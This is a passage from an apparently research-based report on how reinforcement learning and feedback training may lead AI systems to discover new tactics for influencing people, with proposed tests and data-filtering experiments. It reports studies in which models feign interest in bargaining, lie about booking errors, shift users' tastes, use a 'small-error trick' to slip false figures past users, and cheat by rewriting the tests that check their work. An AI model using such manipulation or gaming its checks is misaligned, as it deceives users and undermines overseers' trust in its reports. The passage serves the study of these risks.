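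The adversaries had not copied these tactics, but people have long used similar ones. Swindlers pay the first returns promptly so that victims will hand over larger sums, and slot machines keep people playing by paying out only some of the time.

The tactics also depended on which player the adversary trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a simple learning algorithm, and it led the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time. The same adversary led the simulated human player to choose the target 58.1% of the time. An adversary trained against a poor imitation of people may therefore learn tactics that barely work on real people.

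### What people designed for the same game

The game with two squares came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced in 2019, so the adversary's performance can be compared with that of humans. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the entry that produced the strongest preference. They designed it by hand from the idea that people like regularity. The target gave a reward on every second click at first, and later on every third, fourth and fifth. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. Like the trained adversary, the program hid the other option's rewards by assigning them when the participant seemed committed to the target, and it left any remaining rewards for the final trials.

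Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as with the trained adversary, although the two experiments recruited different people. They won about as many rewards as random choices would have earned.

This hand-made design beat every other entry, but a separate analysis by the competition's organizers found that mathematical models of choice can steer people more effectively than psychological intuition (Technion UK, 2025). The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the winning program by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues reacted to each choice, while many other entries fixed all the rewards in advance. In either case, people designed by hand what the adversary had found by trial and error, so a tactic that a learner finds without being shown it may still be one that people could think of.

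Research on images offers a better candidate for something people would not have thought of. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to a picture, computed to make image-recognition programs misclassify it, can also alter how people classify it. Such a change would be hard to describe in words well enough for another person to reproduce it, whereas anyone can understand and copy the tactic of paying out early. The effect is far weaker in people than in programs.

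### Recommender systems that change tastes

A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos a user sees, can also learn to influence people without processing any text, because it only picks items from a catalog. If developers reward it for long-term engagement, it might get more reward by changing users' tastes than by catering to their existing ones, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

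In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested recommenders on simulated users. Each user's preferences and each item were lists of numbers, and engagement was higher when the two matched. What users saw gradually changed their preferences. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement moved users' preferences toward a single point. A recommender that optimized only for the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

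To measure unwanted influence, they compared how well the chosen items suited the user's actual preferences with how well they would have suited the preferences the user would otherwise have developed:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at time t, uₜ is the user's preferences at that time, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what those preferences would have been under a trusted alternative, such as random recommendations. E is the average over possible outcomes. If D is large, users like what they get mainly because the system has changed what they like. By the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than one they had penalized for shifting preferences.

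The simulated users' tastes changed according to a rule that the researchers took from earlier work. The simulation shows that reinforcement learning will exploit a way of changing tastes if one exists, but it doesn't show how easily real people's tastes change. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

More recent research has made the simulated users more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender using a model that learned from data how users react. When the researchers changed a user's past five-star ratings to one star, the model predicted much less interest in similar items. They also used the model to test recommenders over ten rounds of simulated engagement. The earlier experiment had the same elements, but this study did not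 test whether the recommender changes people's tastes.

Data from real users would be more convincing, but it is easy to misread. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed people more of one kind of content. Their feeds remained different afterwards because the system had learned from their responses. The campaign had revealed tastes that the system had not yet detected, but someone who saw only the lasting change might conclude that the campaign had created those tastes.

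### Feigned interest in a bargaining game

Negotiation is a borderline case because the model was trained on only a small amount of human text. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 typed negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls. Each person knew what the items were worth to them but not to the other person. The researchers first trained a model to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to improve its score against a fixed copy of itself. Their strongest version also planned ahead by simulating five continuations of each of ten possible messages before sending one.

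In one negotiation game, the two hats were worth five points each to the model and the other items were worth nothing. The model first offered the ball in exchange for the hats and all four books. When the person refused, it conceded the worthless books, took the hats and scored the maximum of ten points. Lewis and colleagues found many similar cases and concluded that their models had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design".

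This is weaker evidence of invention than it first appears. People often ask for something they don't want so that they can concede it later. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as "generally honest", so some may not have been. They did not count how often people feigned interest, or how often the imitation model did so before reinforcement learning. The imitation model might have asked for worthless books just because it was bad at keeping track of values. The planning could also have produced the tactic without reinforcement learning. The negotiations are public and include each person's values, so other researchers could check how often people asked for a worthless item and then conceded it.

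The strongest model had two other habits that were less humanlike and didn't work well on people. It often repeated the same demand in different words. This succeeded against the simulated partner, but people tended to walk away, even though that left them with nothing. It also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a different offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, "I agree" usually came near the end, so the model may have learned that the phrase made acceptance more likely.

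As a result, the model's skill carried over poorly to people. It reached a deal in 94.4% of games with the simulated partner but only 57.2% of games with people. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the model that only imitated. But with failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 4.6, slightly less than the imitator's 4.7.

If a newer study of the same game gives the model the idea of feigning interest, it can't show where that behavior comes from. *IB-RL* (2026), for example, instructs the model to "concede low-value items strategically".

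### A survey chatbot with five choices

*AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) describes a chatbot that interviews students and staff about university life. At each turn, a simple learning program chooses one of five kinds of message, and a language model writes it. The message can ask for a specific example, ask for more detail, change the topic, invite the person to continue, or thank them for what they have shared. The program receives a reward when the next answer is longer, more personal, more emotional or more specific than the last.

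Only 4 of the 467 messages in the earlier chatbot's conversations were messages of thanks. Their share was 0.8% in a baseline that copied the earlier chatbot and 7.9% in the best version of the new one. Tang and Shang attribute the increase to learning and say random exploration can't explain it.

But the program chose among its five options at random 30% of the time, which alone would make 6% of its messages thanks. Another version chose at random 15% of the time, which would produce 3%, and it used thanks in 2.9% of messages. In a third version, random choices fell from 40% to 5% during the conversation, which would produce about 4.3%, and the actual figure was 3.8%. Most or all of the increase therefore probably came from random choices. Even if the program had learned to use thanks more often, people had given it that option. The test also used GPT-4o-mini in place of human students.

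### From small games to open conversation

The two-square game and the trust game provide the best evidence that optimization can find effective influence without a demonstration. Their adversaries had only four or five options at each step and could practice hundreds of thousands of times on a simulated player. Even with so few options, the adversary in the two-square game had about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible plans, which is the number of ways to assign 25 rewards to each square over 100 trials. It didn't have to try them all because it was rewarded each time the player chose the target square, so it could improve gradually.

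Open conversation is much harder to explore from scratch. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word messages, nearly all of them gibberish. A model that started with random words would almost never write anything a person could approve of. In practice it has to start from human text, which makes imitation hard to rule out unless researchers control all of its training text.

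Simulating a person well is also harder in conversation than in a choice between two squares. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push its simulated player into situations absent from the human data, where the predictions may be wrong. The bargaining model's repeated demands are an example of what can result. Training on real users avoids this problem, but their reactions are rare and noisy.

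However, a conversation also contains small, repeated choices, such as whether to be warm or cool in the next reply. Over 20 replies, that choice alone allows about a million patterns. A chatbot that can already write both kinds of reply could learn which pattern keeps people coming back, much as the adversary learned when to pay. This would be composition, because the starting model might never have followed that pattern and no text would need to describe it.

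A model would learn to give something up now for more influence later only if its reward covered more than one reply. The adversary in the trust game gave money away early because it was trained on its earnings over all ten rounds. A chatbot rewarded separately for each reply has little incentive to hold back praise now so that it means more later, but one rewarded for how often a person returns over the following month would have that incentive.

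## How to test a trained model for new tactics

Seven tests can help show whether feedback training gave a model a new tactic. None of them involves training another model. Researchers need the starting model, the trained model and the versions saved in between, and one test also requires the training text. They also need a candidate tactic that someone has noticed in the trained model's conversations and described well enough for others to recognize.

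Five of the tests help to grade a candidate. The table shows what each grade of novelty predicts.

| Test | Amplification | Retargeting | Composition | New element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the starting model heavily | The tactic appears | It appears, but no more often with the targeted people | Only the parts appear | At least one part never appears |
| Ask for the tactic and its parts | The model can do it | The model can do it | The model can do each part | The model fails at one part, however researchers ask |
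| Score the trained model's conversations | No step is extremely unlikely | The tactic is equally likely with other people | The sequence of parts is very unlikely | Sentences within one part are very unlikely |
| Follow the saved versions | The tactic becomes more common | Its rates for different people drift apart | Partial forms come first | Early versions lack a part that later ones have |
| Pick the starting model's best answers | The picks usually show the tactic | The picks show it with the same people | The picks lack it | The picks lack it |

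The remaining tests are searching the training text, which shows whether the model could have copied the tactic, and consulting experts, which shows whether people already know it.

### Sampling the starting model heavily

The simplest test is to give the starting model the prompts used in training, draw as many answers as the budget allows, and count how often the tactic appears. The sampling settings should match those of the training run, because some settings prevent a model from choosing its less likely words. If the tactic clearly appears even once in the same circumstances, that is strong evidence that training amplified an existing tactic.

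If the tactic never appears, its rate may still be above zero. A tactic with rate r goes unseen in n answers with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Zero sightings in 300,000 answers therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000, but not how far below. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a count can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

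Whether 1 in 100,000 is low enough depends on how many answers the model generated during training. Williams and colleagues usually generated 160 conversations per setting in each round, so fifty rounds would produce 8,000. A tactic that stayed at 1 in 100,000 would have only an 8% chance of appearing in any of them. If the trained model nevertheless uses the tactic all the time, training probably led to it through intermediate steps. But Yue and colleagues' training run on mathematics generated about 461,000 answers. A tactic with the same rate would appear four or five times in that many, which might be enough for training to make it common. To show that the expected number of chance appearances is no more than 0.1, researchers would have to sample the starting model about 30 times as often as training did, or nearly 14 million times.

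300,000 answers are too many for people to read, so a language model has to look for the tactic. If the model wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, people will have about 300 false alarms to read. If it misses half of the real cases, finding none shows only that the rate is below 1 in 50,000.

An average can also hide a tactic that the starting model uses readily in a few situations. Suppose the tactic appears in 1% of answers to one prompt out of 3,000 and nowhere else. A researcher who draws 100 answers to each prompt has a 37% chance of missing it, but drawing 300 answers to that prompt would give a 95% chance of finding it.

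Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a behavior. They measure this probability for each prompt in the small set, fit a line to the ten highest results on a transformed scale, and extend it. From 900 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which they could calculate from the model's own probabilities without sampling responses. An influence tactic can be worded in countless ways, so researchers would have to sample responses to each prompt repeatedly.

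Researchers could instead search for a prompt that brings out the tactic. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding a failure is different from estimating how likely it is. If no user would write that prompt, the tactic would never have appeared in training, so the reward could not have reinforced it.

Influence experiments usually draw far fewer samples than this test needs. Wei and colleagues compared ways of reducing misconduct by running each version of their prosecutor through 100 test cases five times, for a total of 500 games per version. A tactic that never appeared in those 500 games could still occur in one game out of 170.

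### Asking for the tactic and its parts

A starting model may avoid a tactic it could carry out, especially after safety training. To tell unwillingness from inability, researchers can ask for the tactic directly. They should try describing it plainly, giving a few examples, and asking for a story scene that uses it. They should also have the base model continue a half-finished conversation, since it hasn't been trained to refuse. If none of these prompts produces the whole tactic, researchers can ask for each part separately.

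A new tactic also has to work on people. Almost any model can write something like a guilt trip, but a clumsy one may influence nobody. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured how often a model used manipulative cues separately from how much it changed people's beliefs and behavior. In one condition, they told the model to use specific cues in pursuit of a hidden goal, which shows what it can do on request. In another, they gave it the goal without mentioning the cues and told it not to deceive anyone, which shows what it does unprompted. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model. Running both model conditions on a starting model and its trained version would test whether training produced new tactics.

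Wei and colleagues' single-strategy instructions were a similar request, though they made it for another purpose.

Qu proposes a more detailed method, the handoff curve, to find where a model gets stuck. Researchers supply the first few steps of a known solution and measure how often the model completes the rest. They subtract its success rate without help, then repeat the test with more steps. In the café example, they could show the starting model a conversation in which the assistant has made a small error in the budget and the woman has caught it. If the model often went on to thank her warmly and slip in a larger false figure, the planted error was the only missing step. Qu designed the method for reasoning problems, where a program can check whether the rest is correct. For influence tactics, someone has to judge whether the model completed the same tactic or merely continued the conversation.

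A model that can perform the small-error trick when given a precise description might never have come up with it alone. Success on request therefore rules out a new element but doesn't distinguish amplification from composition. Failure can also mislead, as it did with some of Qu's puzzle-solving models. A model might write an unconvincing hesitation when asked for one, yet hesitate convincingly in the middle of a long conversation.

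### Scoring the trained model's conversations

Researchers can also run the trained model's conversations through the starting model and record the probability it gives to each word. Dividing the trained model's probability for each sentence by the starting model's is more useful than the starting model's probability for a whole conversation, which is low for any long text.

Suppose the trained model is a million times as likely as the starting model to write a certain 20-word sentence. If it is about twice as likely to write each word, the difference is probably one of style. If nearly all of the difference comes from a single word, such as a "but" that turns praise into a warning, that word marks a decision the starting model would rarely have made.

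Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for mathematics in *Sparse but Critical*, using two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The base model's predictions were nearly identical to the trained model's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Even where the predictions differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was seldom a word that the base model would almost never use. At these positions, the base model gave a probability below 1% to about 5% of the first version's top choices and to almost none of the second's.

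Other training methods can make a model favor words that the base model would rarely choose. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), a model trained with one such method was more than ten times as likely as models trained with rival methods to rank first a word that the base model gave a probability below 1 in 1,000. The test used 30 mathematics problems that the base model usually failed. The paper calls the result "genuinely new behavior".

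An improbable word is weak evidence of a new method. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the opening word "Alright" alone produced about a third of the gain, but it isn't a new way to do mathematics. Meng and colleagues found that replacing about 5% of a trained model's words with the base model's choices cut its success from about 25% to 8%, although many of the replacements looked interchangeable to a human reader. To separate style from content in a manipulative conversation, researchers could have the starting model rewrite each message in its own words and then measure how probable the new version is. If the same steps are still improbable, the wording isn't the reason.

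A new tactic can also escape detection because each step seems natural after the one before. Once the woman has caught a small error, almost any assistant would thank her. No sentence in the four-move chain described earlier would be very unlikely in context, but the starting model would almost never produce the whole chain. Researchers therefore need to multiply the probabilities of the moves as well as look for unlikely sentences.

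These measurements all come from mathematics. Other researchers could use them to study influence, since Williams and colleagues published their code and anyone can download the models they started with.

### Following the tactic through training

Researchers can trace how a tactic developed by comparing versions of the model saved during training. They give each version the same prompts, count how often the tactic and its parts appear, and read the early versions' conversations for partial forms of the tactic. If each version occasionally does what the next one does often, small rewarded steps can explain how the tactic developed.

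Researchers have already tracked influence during training this way. Williams and colleagues used a language model to measure how often the booking assistant mentioned the error, lied about it or talked the user out of booking. Wei and colleagues counted 11 kinds of misconduct as training progressed, and Huang and Cai traced sycophancy through hundreds of saved versions. These counts show when a known behavior became common, but not how its form changed.

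Meng and colleagues used a method that needs no labels. They took a final model's answers to mathematics problems and measured how far each earlier version's predictions for the same text had moved from the base model's. The differences grew throughout training but became more concentrated in a small set of words. The overlap between the words affected in earlier versions and the final set grew gradually at first, then became much greater near the end. Applied to a manipulative conversation, the same method would show which sentences became likely first.

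A sudden jump between two saved versions doesn't prove that a tactic is new, since amplification can also look abrupt, and partial forms of the tactic may have appeared and disappeared between saved versions. Once researchers know how a tactic turned out, they can also find something like it in almost any early conversation, and may mistake an ordinary thank-you for the start of the small-error trick. They should therefore write down what would count as a partial form before reading the early conversations. They should also check that conversations containing those forms earned higher rewards, because otherwise training would not have reinforced them.

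### Picking the starting model's best answers

A trained model might use different tactics only because training favors the starting model's highest-rated answers. To test this, researchers draw many answers to each prompt from the starting model, score them with the reward used in training and keep the best. They increase the number of answers drawn until the kept answers earn the same average reward as the trained model's. If the kept answers use a tactic about as often as the trained model does, selection is enough to explain how often the trained model uses it.

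If the tactic is missing from the picks, training may have either invented it or amplified it. Picking the best of n answers makes any kind of answer at most n times as common, so a tactic found in 1 in 100,000 answers would appear in at most about 1 in 1,600 picks from sets of 64. Reinforcement learning can multiply a rate by much more than 64, so it could amplify a tactic that was too rare to show up in the picks.

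Zhang and colleagues show why it helps to compare methods at equal scores. They compared their word-by-word mixture of two models with a mixture that took each whole answer from one model or the other, in proportions that gave the same success rate on a single try. Within 256 tries, the word-by-word mixture solved 67.5% of problems and the whole-answer mixture solved about 61.5%. A better single-try score can't explain that difference.

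Some influence experiments include parts of this test. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested selection without reinforcement learning, and Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy under both selection and reinforcement learning. Williams and colleagues first trained only on the best-rated conversations and got similar harmful behavior, though more slowly and less reliably. Their method involved more than selection, because each round started with the model trained in the previous round.

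### Searching the training text

When developers publish a model's training text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, researchers can search it for the tactic. Searching for the model's exact words would find only copied phrases, so it is better to write many examples of the tactic in different words and settings, use a program to find passages with similar meanings, and have people read the closest matches. The search should include the example answers the model was trained on after pretraining, since other models wrote many of them.

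If the tactic is a composition, the starting model's training text should contain its parts but probably not the full sequence. If it is retargeting, the text should contain the tactic but perhaps not the rule for choosing whom to use it on. If it is amplification, we can be less sure of finding the tactic in the text, because a starting model can produce a tactic that no single passage contains.

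If a search of the training text finds no match for a tactic, that result is informative only if the method reliably finds tactics known to be there. Researchers could first try it on 100 old tricks known to be in the text, such as the scam about a wealthy prisoner who needs money for a bribe. If it found only 60, it would miss similar tactics about 40% of the time. A match shows that the model could have learned the tactic from the text, but not that it did, because the only match might be one line in a consumer warning that had no effect on the model.

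### Why a fixed list can't reveal a new tactic

Someone has to notice a new tactic before anyone can test it, and the usual method of auditing conversations makes that unlikely. For most of the 42 strategies in the Old Bailey experiment, the auditing model received a transcript with the name and definition of one strategy, and answered 1 if the prosecutor used it or 0 if not. A tactic outside the list would produce 42 zeros, or a 1 for whichever strategy it most resembled, so the auditing model had no way to report it as new. Wei and colleagues say they don't claim their list covers every form of misconduct.

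A list of techniques can also seem complete when it isn't. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one of their 40 techniques in 7,654 of 7,657 messages from language models. But a label as broad as "logical appeal" fits most messages, and if a message contained both a sound argument and an unknown tactic, the audit would record only the argument.

Agreement between auditors doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that they apply the list the same way. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditing model's verdicts on 30 of the Old Bailey games. Two annotators using Poungpeth and colleagues' list had an agreement score of 0.85 when all labels were pooled, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests they agreed less about the rare ones.

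Researchers extend these lists when they read a model's outputs and notice something the lists miss. Wei and colleagues took most of their list from earlier work but replaced a vague entry about exploiting weakness with three narrower ones, including telling the listener what to believe. Williams and colleagues found that their booking assistant sometimes carried on as if the failed booking had never happened, for example by asking the user for more details. None of their three labels covered this behavior.

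Researchers are more likely to find a new tactic if they use the labels for known tactics to predict each conversation's reward, then read the conversations that scored much higher than predicted. These may contain an unlisted tactic, although some will have scored higher because of luck or good writing.

### Asking experts who don't know the source

Researchers can look for new tactics without starting from a list of known ones. They mix conversations from the trained model, the starting model and human persuaders, hide where each came from, and ask readers to describe in their own words how the speaker tries to affect the listener. Other people, who also don't know the sources, then group similar descriptions. If all the descriptions in a group come from the trained model's conversations, that group is a candidate for a new tactic.

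The researchers then show the candidates to people who know influence from their work, such as sales trainers, fraud investigators and therapists. The experts should see short descriptions in a uniform style, since a chatbot's phrasing could give away the source. The descriptions should also include some well-known tactics and some that the researchers made up. If the experts say they recognize 90% of the well-known tactics, 30% of the made-up ones and 35% of the candidates, the candidates look much more like the made-up tactics. Many things seem familiar once someone has explained them, so asking the experts for a specific case from before chatbots were common would reduce false recognition.

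The number of experts matters for the same reason as the number of samples. If none of 30 experts knows a tactic, as many as 10% of similar experts might still know it. The experts' fields matter too, since a fraud investigator may not know a trick that most car dealers know.

Researchers should describe the tactic in enough detail that not every expert recognizes it, but not so much that none does. They should ask experts separately about the parts, the sequence and the choice of victim, because a therapist might know every part of a tactic without having seen them combined. The grade depends on the starting model, so expert recognition can't determine it.

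If the experts don't recognize a tactic, researchers still need to try it on people, because it may work only on the simulated user or reward model used in training. The Old Bailey prosecutor's suggestion of an exact probability of guilt may be such a tactic.

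## How to test by controlling what the model has read

To find out whether a model learned a tactic from accounts in its training text, researchers have to change what the model reads. They train two models on the same text, but remove the accounts of the tactic from the second model's copy. If both models start using the tactic during feedback training, the accounts weren't necessary. If only the first does, they probably were. Researchers can't make this comparison with a single finished chatbot, because they don't know what it would have done if it had been trained on different text.

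### What filtering has achieved

Researchers have to filter the text before training starts, because a few hundred steps of further training usually undo attempts to make a finished model forget something. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text without material about biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two suspect terms, such as "pathogen". The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, while their general knowledge hardly changed. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

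Filters work better when they remove specific words and phrases rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they deleted only the medical words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When they deleted whole documents, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less. Both methods worked better on larger models.

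An influence tactic is partly knowledge and partly habit, and habits are harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes precise facts but not general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) partly filtered out one tendency. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text, then asked that model and an unfiltered one what an AI assistant would do in situations where it could deceive people or seize power. The unfiltered model chose the harmful option 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On questions drawn from other sources, the figures were 40% and 22%.

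Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Tice and colleagues found that differences in what models had read still affected them after training on example answers and preferences, but they didn't use reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from studies that added material late in a base model's training. In some of these studies, later training erased the effect.

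### How the text shapes what training amplifies

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) controlled all the text that its models read before reinforcement learning. The text included mathematics solutions in several formats, and reinforcement learning made each model settle on one of them. One model began by using one format in 62% of its answers and another in 28%, but training made it switch almost entirely to the second. A new model that had read twice as much text in the first format began with similar proportions, but it settled on the first format and became less accurate. The extra text therefore changed which format training amplified, though it barely changed the model's answers before training.

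A few examples can also determine whether a model finds a trick at all. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could solve an arithmetic puzzle or cheat by editing the files that checked the answer. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then had the other six imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 190 of those solutions happened to involve cheating. Most of the six learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one cheated in 96% of its answers.

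The examples may also have affected how the models cheated. The model that had seen examples rewrote the test to always pass, while one that had discovered cheating without them changed the puzzle's target number. But these were different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

Reading descriptions of a trick can also help a model find it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a model about 56,000 artificial documents about cheating on coding tests. During reinforcement learning, it learned to cheat faster and more reliably than a model that hadn't read them, and nearly all its runs were cheating after 10 to 15 steps. But the documents also presented cheating as acceptable, so they may have had an effect by making cheating seem acceptable as well as by providing information about it. Both models' instructions already described the tricks.

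### Two corpora and three kinds of training

The same approach could test an influence tactic, such as the small-error trick from the café example, in which a small mistake helps a larger one go unnoticed. This trick is suitable because it has definite steps and a filter could remove accounts of it without removing most human conversation. Sycophancy would be a poor choice because agreement and praise are too common to filter out this way.

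In this design, the assistant checks household budgets, including some costs it can only guess. Before training any models, the researchers should write conversations that use the trick and test whether it raises approval. If it doesn't, training on approval would not reinforce it.

They then prepare two versions of the training text. Searching for suspect words wouldn't find the trick, so a language model has to read the documents and mark passages that describe it or give examples of it. In the second version, they replace the marked passages with accounts of other frauds, so that both models read about deceit equally often. The filter also has to cover the example answers, because Yang and colleagues found the most sycophantic material there.

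Each model then goes through three kinds of training, always starting from the same saved copy:

- Approval: a simulated user rates the conversation, and the rating is the reward.
- Accuracy: the model has the same kinds of conversations, but the reward depends on whether its final figures are right.
- Imitation: the model copies conversations by skilled human persuaders, with no reward. The researchers first remove any conversation that contains the trick.

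The outcome is the share of 1,000 new conversations in which the model completes the whole trick. Readers judge this using a definition written before training, without knowing which model they are judging. Some models will make a small mistake and then a large one by accident, and the accuracy training provides a baseline for how often that happens.

The most important comparison is between approval training and accuracy training for the model that never read about the trick. If that model uses the trick in 30% of conversations after approval training and 1% after accuracy training, the approval reward produced the trick without the accounts. The researchers can then compare this 29-point gap with the gap for the model that read everything. If the second gap is 60 points, the accounts increased the effect but weren't necessary for it.

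One model of each kind isn't enough, because two models can differ by chance even if they read the same text. A larger test could use four base models for each of the two versions of the text and run each of the three kinds of training three times on every base model, for a total of 72 runs. If the accounts had no effect, the four unfiltered models would have only a 1 in 70 chance of ranking in the top four. Each combination of text and training would have 12 runs. If a model finds the trick in only a quarter of runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 will succeed.

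Training the base models would take the most computing time. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so eight of that size would take about 160,000 hours.

The table shows what the main patterns would mean.

| Unfiltered, approval | Filtered, approval | Filtered, accuracy | Filtered, imitation | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Rare | Rare | Rare | The model needed the accounts, at least within this much training |
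| Common | Common | Rare | Rare | Approval produced the trick without the accounts |
| Common | Common | Rare | Common | General practice in persuasion is enough, or the human conversations still contain the trick |
| Common | Common | Common | Rare or common | The trick doesn't depend on approval, or readers are counting ordinary mistakes |
| Rare | Common | Rare | Rare | The unfiltered model found an easier way to win approval |
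| Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare | Training was too short or too narrow to find the trick |

The second pattern would be the most interesting. To grade it, the researchers would draw many samples from the filtered starting model and prompt it for each step. They should also read the filtered model's other successful conversations, because it may have found a different tactic.

### A market town with a secret

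Ordinary text is too varied for anyone to be certain that a filter has removed everything it should. With an artificial world, researchers avoid this problem by writing all the text, as they did in the rewrite experiment.

For example, a program could generate millions of stories about buying and selling in an invented market town. Sellers greet people, talk about the weather, describe their goods, mention rivals and name a price. Buyers decide based only on price and need. A small model learns to write the sellers' lines, then trains with a simulated buyer, earning more reward for higher prices.

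The buyer is a short program with one planted weakness. It pays double if the seller mentions rain in the first message and praises a rival in the third. No story mentions this weakness, and the researchers delete any story in which the sequence occurs by chance. This test plants the tactic itself, unlike Williams and colleagues' favorite-color test, which planted a sign of whom to flatter. Researchers could also give the weakness to only 2% of buyers, since in the therapy experiment a chatbot learned to target a group that small.

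Suppose the starting model mentions rain in one of 20 first messages and praises a rival in one of 50 third messages. If these choices are independent, the sequence appears in one in 1,000 conversations, or about eight times in 8,000 training conversations. Adding a third step with a 1 in 50 chance would lower the rate to one in 50,000, and the whole sequence would probably never appear in training. The researchers could lengthen the sequence until training no longer produces it, then test whether small rewards for the early steps help.

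If the model learned the sequence, it would have found an influence tactic from a person's reactions alone. This would count as composition, because the stories contained both moves. A model trained with a buyer who lacks the weakness should not adopt the sequence. The researchers could test for a new element by making the buyer respond to a greeting that no story contains and that the starting model can't produce even when asked. Training would probably fail, but a success would be hard to explain unless the model had invented the greeting.

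If the model failed to learn even the two-step sequence after several chances, the training method would be too weak for researchers to conclude much from a failure on harder tactics. If it failed only on longer sequences, they would know roughly how long a sequence this model could discover. Neither result would show whether people have weaknesses that nobody has described.

### Leaks, rebuilding and small models

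Even careful filters let through some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages, learned some French from stray phrases in those pages. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931. An early version could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, and a later version still had information about the division of Germany after the Second World War.

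Leaks can also come from the other models used in training. The early version of talkie began writing in lists after reinforcement learning with a modern Claude model as the judge. In the budget experiment, a simulated user trained on text about the small-error trick might recognize the trick and describe it. The filtered model could then use that description, just as O'Brien and colleagues' models could use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt.

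Asking the filtered model to perform the trick won't reliably reveal a leak. Some of Qu's models seemed unable to perform a puzzle operation when asked for it alone, but reinforcement learning raised their success rate on puzzles that needed it from less than 1% to between 17% and 40%.

A better check is to train several models after removing 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the accounts that the filter finds. If the leftover accounts are responsible, the trick should appear later in training for models that had fewer of them in their data. Khalifa and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the share of cheating examples. If the trick appears equally soon in every model, leftover accounts are a less likely explanation.

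Training the model against any remaining accounts of the trick would spoil a test of discovery, because the model might then fail to find the trick only because of that training. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with this kind of training, but does so to suppress medical knowledge.

Filtering the training text by date is simpler. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern counterpart to talkie with the same design, so researchers could train both models on human feedback and look for tactics first described after 1930. The dates would be uncertain, since people may have used a tactic long before anyone described it. The two models' training texts also differ in much more than one tactic.

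A model could also rebuild a missing tactic from related knowledge. In one experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model learned only the distances from an unnamed city to other places, and worked out that the city was Paris. Smaller models were less reliable at this kind of inference. A filtered model that has read about false modesty, gratitude and fraud might put together the small-error trick in a similar way. The filtering experiment would still be valid, but the trick would count as a composition, and as evidence that removing accounts of a tactic doesn't prevent a model from finding it. Researchers could then also remove accounts of related tricks to see which ones the model needed.

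Small models may explore too little to find anything, as happened with two of Qu's three models. Size can also change what training amplifies. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a larger model ended up using a different format from a smaller one pretrained on the same text. A success in a small model shows that discovery is possible, but a failure is only weak evidence about the much larger models that companies train.

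### The simulated user

The main obstacle is that a language model simulates the user. Feedback training can teach a model only the weaknesses of whoever gives the feedback, and language models are poor substitutes for people.

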